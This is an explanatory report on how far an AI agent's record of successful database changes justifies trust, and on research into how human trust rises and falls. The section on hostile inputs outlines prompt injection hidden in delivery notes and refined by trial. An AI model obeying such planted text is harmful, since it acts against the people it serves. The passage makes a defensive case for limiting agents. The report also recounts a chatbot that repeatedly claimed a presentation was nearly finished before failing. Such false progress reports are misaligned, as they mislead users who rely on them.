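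Even small differences between tasks can affect whether an agent succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four variants right every time over repeated tries. All five scored 100% when given several tries to get an answer right, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

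If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all eight answers right, two for each variant, only 78% of the time. Consistency was poor but still better than that, so the errors seem to cluster in certain groups of questions. This is another reason to keep separate records for different kinds of work.

The 86% does not predict how an agent will perform on databases, because each question needed only one answer, errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues had built the groups around questions that at least one model had got wrong. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports inconsistency in agents too. It tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, repeating each customer-service or general-assistant task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many did worse when the researchers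 reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. One successful migration therefore gives the engineer only limited evidence about even the next migration of the same kind.

### Rare disasters

Suppose one change in 100,000 would destroy the order database and cost the company $10 million. This has only a 3% chance of happening during 3,000 changes, so the clean record is almost no evidence against it. Yet the risk costs an average of $100 per change, and a $2 check with an even chance of catching the error would save an average of $50. The engineer would need 300,000 clean changes to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000, which would take about 24 years at 50 changes per working day.

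Software can contain faults that appear far less often than this. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* keeps safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

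The engineer's log should also record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses software that decides when a self-driving car must intervene to avoid danger. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that a log which omits this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret it cautiously. The engineer's log has the same problem if an entry reading "one failure" could mean either a misspelt label or a deleted table.

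### Linked failures and hostile inputs

The rule of three assumes that each change is an independent trial. If the agent makes one decision a day and applies it to 50 servers, 3,000 clean changes amount to about 60 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5% rather than 0.1%, and one bad decision may break all 50 servers at once.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when a cautious assessor only suspects such links, and the software can't be free of faults, more clean tests can eventually reduce the confidence the assessor may place in a given reliability bound. A very long clean run could mean that the tests keep repeating one another, not that the software is reliable. The problem goes away if the software might be free of faults, as a simple safety system in a nuclear reactor might be, but that is implausible for an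 AI agent.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones. Someone could hide instructions to the agent in an order's delivery notes, try different wordings until one works, and then use it repeatedly. The agent's success with thousands of ordinary delivery notes is very weak evidence about how it would handle a malicious one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures performance under ordinary variation and accidental faults but excludes attacks, so a high score on its measures wouldn't show that the agent can resist them either. The engineer has to limit what the agent can do after reading text from strangers, however good its record is.

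### Model updates

If a supplier replaces the model inside an agent without changing the agent's name, the 3,000 clean changes are the record of a different system. The new model may well be better on average but worse at the company's migrations. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it.

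Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much an old record is worth after a replacement. Suppose the engineer knows that the old version's failure rate was *p* and has confidence *q* that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the expected failure rate of the new version is

1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*.

If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 95%, this comes to 5.1%, about fifty times the old rate. The figure is so high because it allows for a 5% chance that the new version fails every time. A few tests would expose such a version. Littlewood and colleagues give a second formula, for software that has passed a series of tests. Under that formula, 100 clean changes after the update bring the worst case down to about 0.12%. This assumes that the engineer would notice any failure in those 100 changes, and that the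 changes are typical of the work to come.

Littlewood and colleagues show that the simpler approach, carrying over the old estimate as a prior and adding the new successes to it, is too optimistic even when the new version is certain to be at least as good. For example, suppose there were even odds that the old version was flawless or had a fault that made it fail once in ten changes. If the update didn't affect the fault, 100 clean changes by the new version would practically rule it out. But if the update reduced the fault's failure rate to once in 1,000 changes, there would still be a 48% chance that the new version had the fault after 100 clean changes, because the improvement made it harder to detect.

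### Widening and narrowing an agent's autonomy

The engineer can decide separately for each kind of task when to stop reading every change. Putting the upper bound 3/*n* into the rule for checking gives the number of clean changes needed:

*n* > 3 × *c* × *L* ÷ *k*.

For *L*, the engineer should use a serious loss that the task could plausibly cause. A skimmed change still counts as only a fraction of a clean one. With a $2 check that catches half of all failures, the agent needs 75 clean changes when the possible loss is $100 and 7,500 when it is $10,000. For a loss of $10 million it needs 7.5 million, so the engineer should keep requiring approval for such changes or block the agent from making them.

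With the posterior mean, a third as many clean changes would be enough. Winkler and colleagues would prefer to use the mean and account for any further doubts in the prior. But few engineers will work out a prior for each kind of task, and requiring more clean changes leaves some margin for changes that were not quite independent or alike.

Autonomy can also grow in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method that limits the first deployment of self-driving cars and expands it as evidence of safe driving builds up. The engineer could let the agent change settings on one server, then on ten, then on all of them, reading only one change in 50. If a failure turns up, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The agent then needs over 50% more changes to reach the same standard, and the engineer should read every change of that kind until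 it does.

After a model update, the engineer should go back to reading every change. At the worst-case failure rate of 5.1%, a $2 check on a $100 change saves $2.55, so even $100 changes are worth reading at first. After five of them have been fully checked and found clean, the worst case falls to about 0.4% and the saving to 22 cents, which is less than the check costs. For $10,000 changes, the engineer should restart the count from zero, because a few clean changes can't show that the failure rate is low enough.

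None of this works if the engineer doesn't know about an update. The engineer can ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed or to announce changes, and can record the version beside each log entry. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also recommends repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as databases and tools change. Running the same migrations every week on a copy of the database would catch some of these declines and some unannounced updates.

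## How does trust respond to successes and failures?

The engineer's record justifies a certain amount of trust, but few people work out a failure rate after each change. To find out what they do instead, psychologists have had volunteers use an imperfect automatic aid many times in a row and rate their trust as they went. Most of these studies lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and the longest described here ran for three days, so they show how trust forms and reacts but don't show where it stands after six months.

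### Three regularities

Muir, whose 1987 model helped start the field, later published a trust questionnaire with Moray. Operators use it to rate how well they can predict a machine from moment to moment, how far they can count on it, and how much faith they have that it will handle future situations. Their answers will depend largely on what the machine has done so far.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray tracked how trust changed from trial to trial. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each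 fault. Lee and Moray then wrote an equation that predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred.

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with many more failures. In each of 40 trials, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and then gave a final answer. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100, depending on how the person had done, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. These changes did not differ significantly in size with the aid's overall reliability. People with the 90% aid still finished with an average trust of 82, against 57 for those with the 70% aid, who had seen three times as many failures.

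Researchers describe three patterns: trust depends on its previous level (continuity), failures move it more than successes (negativity bias), and it settles as people get used to a system (stabilisation). Most of the evidence came from students doing simple tasks until Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested all three patterns on 50 licensed pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*. Each pharmacist checked 200 simulated prescriptions with help from an AI that identified pills from photographs. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI was right only 79% of the time. Each trust rating was close to the one before it and less close to older ones. On a 100-point scale, failures moved trust by an average of 15.8 points and successes by 3.0, and both effects shrank with repetition.

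The same mistake can reduce trust by different amounts depending on what happens next. In the picture experiment, people who had first answered correctly lost 5.0 points of trust when a wrong recommendation led them to a wrong final answer, but only 3.7 when they kept their own answer. An engineer who stops a bad migration may therefore lose less trust in the agent than one who lets it through. Trust also seems to fall more when the AI interrupts. Kim and colleagues found that pharmacists lost 18.1 points when the AI wrongly objected to a correct decision they had already made, and 16.0 when its wrong opinion was on the screen from the start.

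### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built the three regularities into a simple model. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts that

trust = α / (α + β).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which gives the model its name. A Beta distribution is a curve that describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person.

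Suppose the engineer starts with 2 in each total, and that a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 5 to β.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| After 55 more successes | 77 | 7 | 0.92 |

One failure can cancel the gains from many successes, but it lowers trust less after a long record of success. If the engineer had seen 200 successes first, the totals would be 202 and 2, and the same failure would lower trust only from 0.99 to 0.97. Returning trust to its old level would still take 505 more successes, because each one would now raise it so little.

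If the agent's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f),

where *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the amounts that a success and a failure add. With the weights in the example, trust in an agent that is right 99% of the time settles at about 0.95.

The estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) for the agent's failure rate after *n* clean changes is a special case of this model, in which both totals start at 1 and each outcome adds 1. Even with successes and failures weighted equally, a failure changes trust more than a success does when trust is already high. With a success total of 22 and a failure total of 2, a success would raise trust by 0.003 and a failure would lower it by 0.037, eleven times as much. The failure is more surprising and carries more information, so a strong reaction to it doesn't prove that the operator is irrational.

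Real people also weight successes and failures more evenly than 1 and 5. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the model to 130 people who each did 100 trials with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. The average weight was 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure. But the 91 people whom the model described well gave successes slightly more weight than failures on average (2.21 against 1.88). Another 25, whom Chung and Yang call disbelievers, hardly trusted the detector at any point. The trust of the remaining 14 swung widely, and the model fitted it poorly.

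The largest group also started with average totals of 232 and 128. With totals that large, one failure lowers trust by about 0.003, so these people's ratings changed far more slowly than the engineer's in the example.

### Does a long record protect trust from a failure?

In the example, a failure lowers trust by 0.16 after 20 successes and by 0.02 after 200. The evidence is divided on whether operators behave this way. If they do, someone who has supervised a good agent for months will barely react to its first serious mistake.

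Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with simulated drones. Its predictions were off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. They think this is partly because their model gives each outcome less weight as experience builds up. The pharmacists' ratings fit this too, since each failure moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. But these pharmacists saw a failure in about one of every five prescriptions, so they may have got used to failures, rather than being less affected by them because of earlier successes. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that errors might stand out more when an AI rarely makes any.

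*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against the Beta model, which gives old and new outcomes equal weight. The paper reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with automated advice. After each of 120 or 160 decisions, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Recent outcomes strongly affected these estimates, an effect the Beta model cannot reproduce. Among students for whom one model clearly fitted best, that model was the Beta model for at most 9% in any condition.

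The best model overall was a version of the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since the rate is fixed, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.99 by the same amount whether the record behind it is long or short. The winning version runs a slow and a fast estimate side by side. It normally uses the slow one, and switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart.

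In one condition, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate was 0.35, and the average gap needed for a switch was 0.31. With these settings, both estimates are close to 1 after 200 successes. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.97 and the fast one to 0.65. That gap is just large enough for a switch, so the person's estimate drops to 0.65. A single success then brings the two close enough for the slow estimate to take over again, at 0.97. On this account, the engineer would lose a lot of confidence after a failure and regain nearly all of it after one good change. There was a hint of something similar in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people caught far fewer silent defects once a correct task had followed a visible failure.

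This does not refute the Beta model. Strickland and colleagues tested a version that weighted successes and failures equally, and they asked for estimates of reliability, which are only one part of trust. In most conditions, the advice also became better or worse without warning, which makes it reasonable to give recent outcomes more weight. People also differed a good deal, and some barely changed their estimates. None of these experiments directly tested the model by comparing a first failure after 20 successes with a first failure after 200.

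### When reliability changes

An agent may improve or deteriorate while someone is supervising it. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge the main colour of an image with the help of an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. When reliability rose from 50% to 100%, trust also declined. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough.

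The Beta model can produce all three results. A steady rise in reliability from 50% to 100% produces about 225 successes and 75 failures. With the weights from the engineer's example, trust starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.38, even though the last trials are almost flawless, because there are too few later successes to outweigh the early failures. A steady rise from 70% to 100% produces about 255 successes and 45 failures, and trust ends at 0.53, slightly above its starting point.

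Two later experiments are harder to explain with the model. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated the rise in reliability from 50% to 100% and the fall from 100% to 50% with 80 people, who now gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Trust stayed flat in both groups, but when people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

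These participants never learned whether their answers were right, and the images were split 51 to 49 between the two colours, so they could hardly have tracked the aid's mistakes. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more than the other group throughout, even when their aid's reliability had fallen to 50% and the other group's had risen to 100%. The analysis seems to have treated each person's repeated ratings as coming from different people, so this gap is less certain than its reported significance suggests.

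The three theories of timing conflict. In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. Under the delta rule, recent errors matter most, but in Holland and Neyedli's experiment the early ones did. The conflict may come partly from the questions the researchers asked. The students classifying ships estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right, while the people judging colours rated how much they could trust the system. An operator could well come to expect fewer errors from an agent, and use it more, without changing the opinion of it they formed in the first week.

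If so, the engineer could trust an agent too little because of a bad first month, even though it has since improved, or too much because of a good first month, even though an update has made it worse.

### Advice from language models

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments on how trust in conversational AI responds to successes and failures. People first answered 30 reasoning questions, for example about physics or probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that had been instructed to argue for a particular answer, and they could change their own answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. The researchers measured how often people came to agree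 with the model.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, they gave in to the model 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. The students felt unsure about these questions, so they often gave in even after four confirmed errors in a row. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback and gave in at about the same rate whatever the model's record (90%, 88% and 89%, in the same order).

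The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback, and to have conversations with the model or see one-line hints. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and received feedback, 67% gave in if the model had been accurate earlier, compared with 21% if it had been inaccurate. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

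The students without feedback noticed some of the model's errors. In the earlier conversations, they accepted 81% of true answers but only 48% of false ones. But rejecting a false answer did not make them warier of the model afterwards. An engineer who overrules the agent on a migration and never finds out who was right may likewise go on trusting it as before.

Reliance started high and grew little. In the fourth experiment, people gave in to an AI model 83% of the time when it disagreed with them in the first conversation and 90% of the time after four correct answers, a rise that was not statistically significant. Reliance had little room to grow, however, and the comparison was uneven because the model argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. An exploratory comparison that corrected for this found a rise from 74% to 90%, though a different correction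 made the rise less certain. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models seems to start high and is lost rather than gained.

That differs from the idea that operators slowly learn to trust an agent. If people trust it from the start, their trust after months of use may be due less to its successes than to the lack of any evidence that would lower their trust. But these were five short conversations in a single session, with little at stake and a model instructed to persuade. A programmer giving an agent access to a live database for the first time may be much more cautious.

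The experiments' results on feedback also seem to conflict. Feedback changed reliance in Jones and colleagues' study but did not make trust follow reliability in Holland and Neyedli's. Jones and colleagues compared models that had been right every time, half the time or never, whereas the reliability of Holland and Neyedli's colour aid changed by only ten percentage points every 50 trials. People may need feedback to calibrate their trust, but it may not be enough to reveal a gradual change.

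### Errors that come to light late or never

In most of these experiments, people learned of each failure within seconds. Guo and Yang list this immediate feedback among their model's assumptions and call for research on delayed results. The engineer may hear of a failure from a customer weeks later, or not at all.

A failure that nobody notices counts as a success in the Beta model. Suppose the agent fails once in 100 changes and the engineer's trust follows the example weights, with a failure adding five times as much as a success. If the engineer notices every failure, trust settles at 0.95, which is too low if one reads it as an expected success rate. If the engineer notices one failure in five, trust settles at 0.99, which happens to match the agent's actual success rate because the extra weight on each noticed failure makes up for the four that go unnoticed. If the engineer then checks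 less and notices only one in twenty, trust rises to 0.9975, as though the agent failed once in 400 changes.

The two models treat errors discovered late differently. Suppose the engineer learns in March that a migration in January lost some orders. In the Beta model, the engineer can move that migration from the success total to the failure total, and trust ends up where it would have been had the news come at once, though the engineer has been approving changes with too much trust in the meantime. Under the delta rule, the news lowers trust as a new failure would, and a few good changes then undo most of the drop. Nobody in these experiments received bad news weeks late, so the results don't show which model is more accurate.

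The engineer shouldn't wait for trust to correct itself in either case. An agent that lost orders in January may have made the same mistake in every similar migration since, and rereading those migrations would show whether it failed once or twenty times. Harmless failures belong in the record too. If the agent deletes a table that happens to have a fresh backup, that is as much evidence about how often it fails as a deletion that lost the company a week of orders. The engineer may still be inclined to forgive the harmless deletion, as people in the picture experiment partly forgave wrong advice that did no damage.

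## What have studies lasting weeks, months or years found about trust?

The laboratory experiments lasted three days at most, but the engineer has been supervising the agent for six months. Some researchers have followed people's trust in an automated system over weeks or months, and others have studied people who had already used one for years. The systems they studied included invoice software, cruise control, railway signalling and fighter jets, but none was an AI agent like the engineer's.

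### The first months

In August 2020, a German public university replaced its paper invoices with an electronic system that staff had to use. Researchers surveyed the staff a month before the launch, shortly after they began using the system, and five and ten months after the launch. 313 people answered at least one survey, rating statements such as "I completely trust the system" from 1 to 7.

Average trust was 3.85 before anyone had used the system and rose by about a third of a point by the next survey. It then stayed fairly level until the five-month survey and rose again by the ten-month one. Extra training sessions that the university held between those two surveys may explain the second rise, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

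The sources of trust seemed to change too. Before the launch, people who generally trusted technology trusted the new system more, but this difference was no longer detectable once they had used it. Ease of use was most strongly linked to trust at the start. People's ratings of the system's reliability predicted their trust at first use and after five months, but not after ten. At ten months, trust was associated with ease of use, the believability of the system's information and the perceived competence of the people in charge of it. If operators' trust in an agent also came to depend on convenience, that trust might not change much when the agent's error rate did.

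Trust can settle much faster than this. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car in front. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers who had never used ACC read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust followed the power law of learning, under which each repetition adds less than the one before. It levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel, and did not decline afterwards.

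Trust may therefore depend more on hours of use than on how many months have passed. If the engineer's trust developed like these drivers', it settled within days and has changed very little over most of the six months since then.

### Expected and unexpected failures

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation that includes the study of 15 drivers, also describes a simulator experiment on how people react when cruise control can't handle a situation and they have to step in. Over six weeks, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times with identical cruise control. One group had read an accurate description of the system, another had read a flattering one that left out its problems, and a third had read one that added problems which never occurred.

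Trust rose steadily in the group with the accurate description, and it also rose, from a lower starting point, in the group that had read about imaginary problems. In the group with the flattering description, it kept falling. Since all three groups used the same system on the same road, the difference must have come from what they expected. The Beta model, in which every failure lowers trust, does not include expectations. There were only 17 people in each group, but the result suggests that an operator who knows an agent's weaknesses in advance may go on trusting it after encountering them.

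In both the simulator and the road study, drivers tended to forget limits of the system that they had read about but not experienced. In the simulator, they were already less alert to these limits on the second drive. Longer use doesn't necessarily help. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* followed drivers through six months with driver-assistance technology. Those who knew little about it at the start did not improve, and some understood it less well at the end.

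The engineer may have read in January that the agent sometimes mishandles migrations with duplicate customer records. If no such migration has come up by June, the engineer may have forgotten the warning, even though the agent hasn't improved at these migrations.

### A simulated month with a feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied what happens when a system works well for weeks and then fails badly. They asked 110 people, mostly students or people with an academic background, to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. On each simulated day, participants made a choice and then watched a video. They could take an enjoyable jungle trip or a boring drive to a village, where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three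 days in a row. The cat died if the participant chose the jungle trip on all three days.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust at the end of the period (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose mostly in the first week, but participants kept reducing their checks after that. Between the first and third weeks, trust rose by 8% and the number of checks fell by 28%. By the end, 58% of the cats had died.

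After the robot malfunctioned in the fourth week, trust fell below its starting level, while the number of checks rose only slightly. That week's count included days before the malfunction, and participants who weren't checking didn't find out about it until the cat was dead. The small rise therefore doesn't show that people kept relying on a robot they no longer trusted. A fifth week would have shown how much more they checked once they knew.

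A week of good performance also largely outweighed earlier evidence of failure. Before the trip, average trust was 6.5 among participants who had watched the robot prepare food successfully and 3.5 among those who had watched it fail. After one week, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. Good versus bad customer reviews made a smaller initial difference to trust, and that difference disappeared within a week.

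Ullrich and colleagues call the result overtrust. By the rule of three, a failure rate of up to 14% a day is still plausible after 21 days without a failure. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have been enough to save the cat, but participants averaged fewer checks than that even in the first week. The many cat deaths don't prove overtrust, because a sensible risk can turn out badly. The cat was also imaginary and the jungle videos were more fun than the drive, so people might check more often on a real pet.

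### Breaks in use

Trust may also change while operators are away from an agent, such as on holiday or on another project. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues measured how much 25 people trusted a simulated self-driving car during two sessions a week apart. Trust rose during the first session for 17 people, and 12 of them trusted the car less when they returned. It fell for seven, and six of them trusted the car more when they returned. Hunter and colleagues suggest that people forget some of the trust or distrust they have gained.

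A simpler explanation is that both changes are calculated from the same rating, the one given at the end of the first session. If someone gives an unusually high rating then, their trust will seem to rise during the session and fall during the week. If each person's ratings varied at random around a fixed level, the correlation between the two changes would be −0.5, and Hunter and colleagues found −0.57. They also cite an experiment in which trust did not change significantly over an eight-week break, though its simulated car never failed. The evidence that trust fades during a break is therefore weak.

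### Years of experience

Few researchers have measured the same people's trust for longer than a year. Others have interviewed or observed people with long experience. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) examines logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They had come to trust it even though they could clearly describe its faults. But its inconsistencies, and frequent attempts to improve it, had disrupted their trust and made the system harder to understand and control. The experts also overrode correct decisions when they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. For instance, a planner might reject the most efficient schedule because it would exhaust a driver.

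Tesla also updates its driver-assistance system constantly. *Dynamic Trust Formation in AI‐Enabled Automation* traces drivers' experiences with the system through their posts on an online forum. Drivers kept reassessing their trust as they had new experiences and learned more about the system, and they adapted to it in different ways. Their trust also became compartmentalised, so that a driver might, for example, trust the system on motorways but not at junctions. This resembles what Lee and See call specificity.

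The cruise-control result may apply only partly to AI agents. Trust levelled off when 15 people drove the same car on the same route, but the engineer's agent changes with every update, so the engineer's trust may keep shifting as the Tesla drivers' did.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, briefly takes control of a fighter jet when it detects that the jet is about to hit the ground. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that the US Air Force introduced it in September 2014 after decades of development, and that researchers planned to study pilots' trust in it for four years. *Distrust of Automation* (2021) presents the long delay as a case of people trusting automation too little. Its other case is a 2015 helicopter crash that killed 11 people. The disoriented crew had set up an automatic hover but engaged it far too late.

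Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year and concluded that they generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware problems, and came to trust the system more because it performed reliably and saved lives. They may have been right about the hardware, but an operator who always blames faults on something outside the system could keep trusting it as it gets worse.

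In a separate survey of 142 Air Force pilots, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying, so most pilots can't have based their trust on seeing it save them. They had to rely on training, test results and other pilots' stories. Reviews of the feeding robot soon stopped mattering to its users, but they could check its work every day. For rare and disastrous errors, the engineer is more like the pilots and may learn more from other companies' accidents than from the agent's daily work.

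Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers who had used automatic route-setting software for at least five years. Each observation lasted 90 minutes, so the study shows how experienced signallers work but not how their trust had changed. On average, they spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, but one monitored for 16% of the time and another for 73%.

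Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the software and a better understanding of it than those who intervened most. Trust did not differ significantly between those who monitored most and least. Each group had only five to eight people. The comparisons covered 19 statements for each of three activities, so chance could have produced about three significant differences. Balfe and colleagues found nine, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although trains were running smoothly on both.

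### The studies compared

| Study | People and system | Length | Main finding on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university study | 313 staff, invoice software | 11 months, four surveys | Rose, levelled off and rose again |
| Beggiato and colleagues | 15 drivers, cruise control | Two months, ten drives | Levelled off after the fifth drive |
| *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* | 51 people, simulated cruise control | Six weeks, three drives | Rose when people knew the limits, fell when they didn't |
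| Hunter and colleagues | 25 people, simulated self-driving car | Two sessions a week apart | Partly reversed during the break, perhaps by chance |
| Ullrich and colleagues | 110 people, imaginary feeding robot | 28 simulated days | Rose for three weeks, then collapsed after a malfunction |
| *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* | Logistics experts, AI planner | Interviews after several years of use | Grew despite known faults, but changes to the system disrupted it |
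| *Dynamic Trust Formation in AI‐Enabled Automation* | Tesla drivers, driver assistance | Forum posts over time | Kept changing with new experiences and information |
| Ho and colleagues | F-16 pilots, collision avoidance | First year of a field study | Grew with reliable performance, alongside some scepticism |
| Balfe and colleagues | 21 signallers, route-setting software | One or two 90-minute observations after at least five years of use | Higher among those who intervened less |

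Most studies that measured trust repeatedly from first use found that it rose early and then changed little, when the system worked as people expected. Their findings about what happens later differ, and the differences seem to depend on events such as training, updates and failures rather than on the passage of time.

### Trust and reliance follow different paths

Even if trust settles in the first few days, checking may keep falling. In the feeding-robot experiment, people kept reducing their checks after most of the rise in trust was over. An engineer whose trust score stayed the same from the second month to the sixth could still be reading far fewer of the agent's changes by the sixth.

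Trust may also stop predicting behaviour as the behaviour becomes a habit. At the German university, the researchers measured reliance by how much less often people copied and printed invoices, which the new system made unnecessary. People who trusted the system more had cut down more at first use and after five months, but the link was no longer significant after ten months. The researchers suggest that by then people had got used to the new routine. So few people may also have still been printing invoices that reliance barely varied from person to person.

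Stated trust may not predict what people do in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues compared how users and non-users of adaptive cruise control reacted when the system failed (*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, 2015). Drivers' trust had no effect on their reactions, but users' understanding of the system did.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation that includes the logistics interviews, also reports several experiments. In one, people planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks. The dissertation concludes that trust and reliance are related but develop differently. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little after its performance changed. Familiarity also made people more tolerant of errors,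 which helped trust recover but was not always appropriate.

### Using a system without trusting it

The university staff had to use the invoice system whether they trusted it or not, but even people with a free choice may keep using an AI they consider unreliable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. The users often kept using AI after serious errors because they felt it made them more capable.

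One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly told her it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who had received a wrong figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

The engineer may be approving changes for the same reason. The agent saves hours of work every day, even when the engineer has doubts about a migration. A manager who took six months of approvals as a sign of trust might try to lower that trust by showing the engineer the agent's errors. This will do little good if the engineer already knows about the errors and is approving changes to save time.

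The logistics experts were the opposite case. They trusted the planner but sometimes overrode it for the sake of their colleagues, so an override doesn't always mean distrust.

### People missing from the studies

Survivorship is the error of judging a whole group by those who remain in it. Dropouts can make average trust rise as if users were coming to trust the system more, just as they can shift an average catch rate. If many distrustful users of a new system quit in the first month and nobody else leaves, average trust rises early and then levels off, even if nobody's trust has changed.

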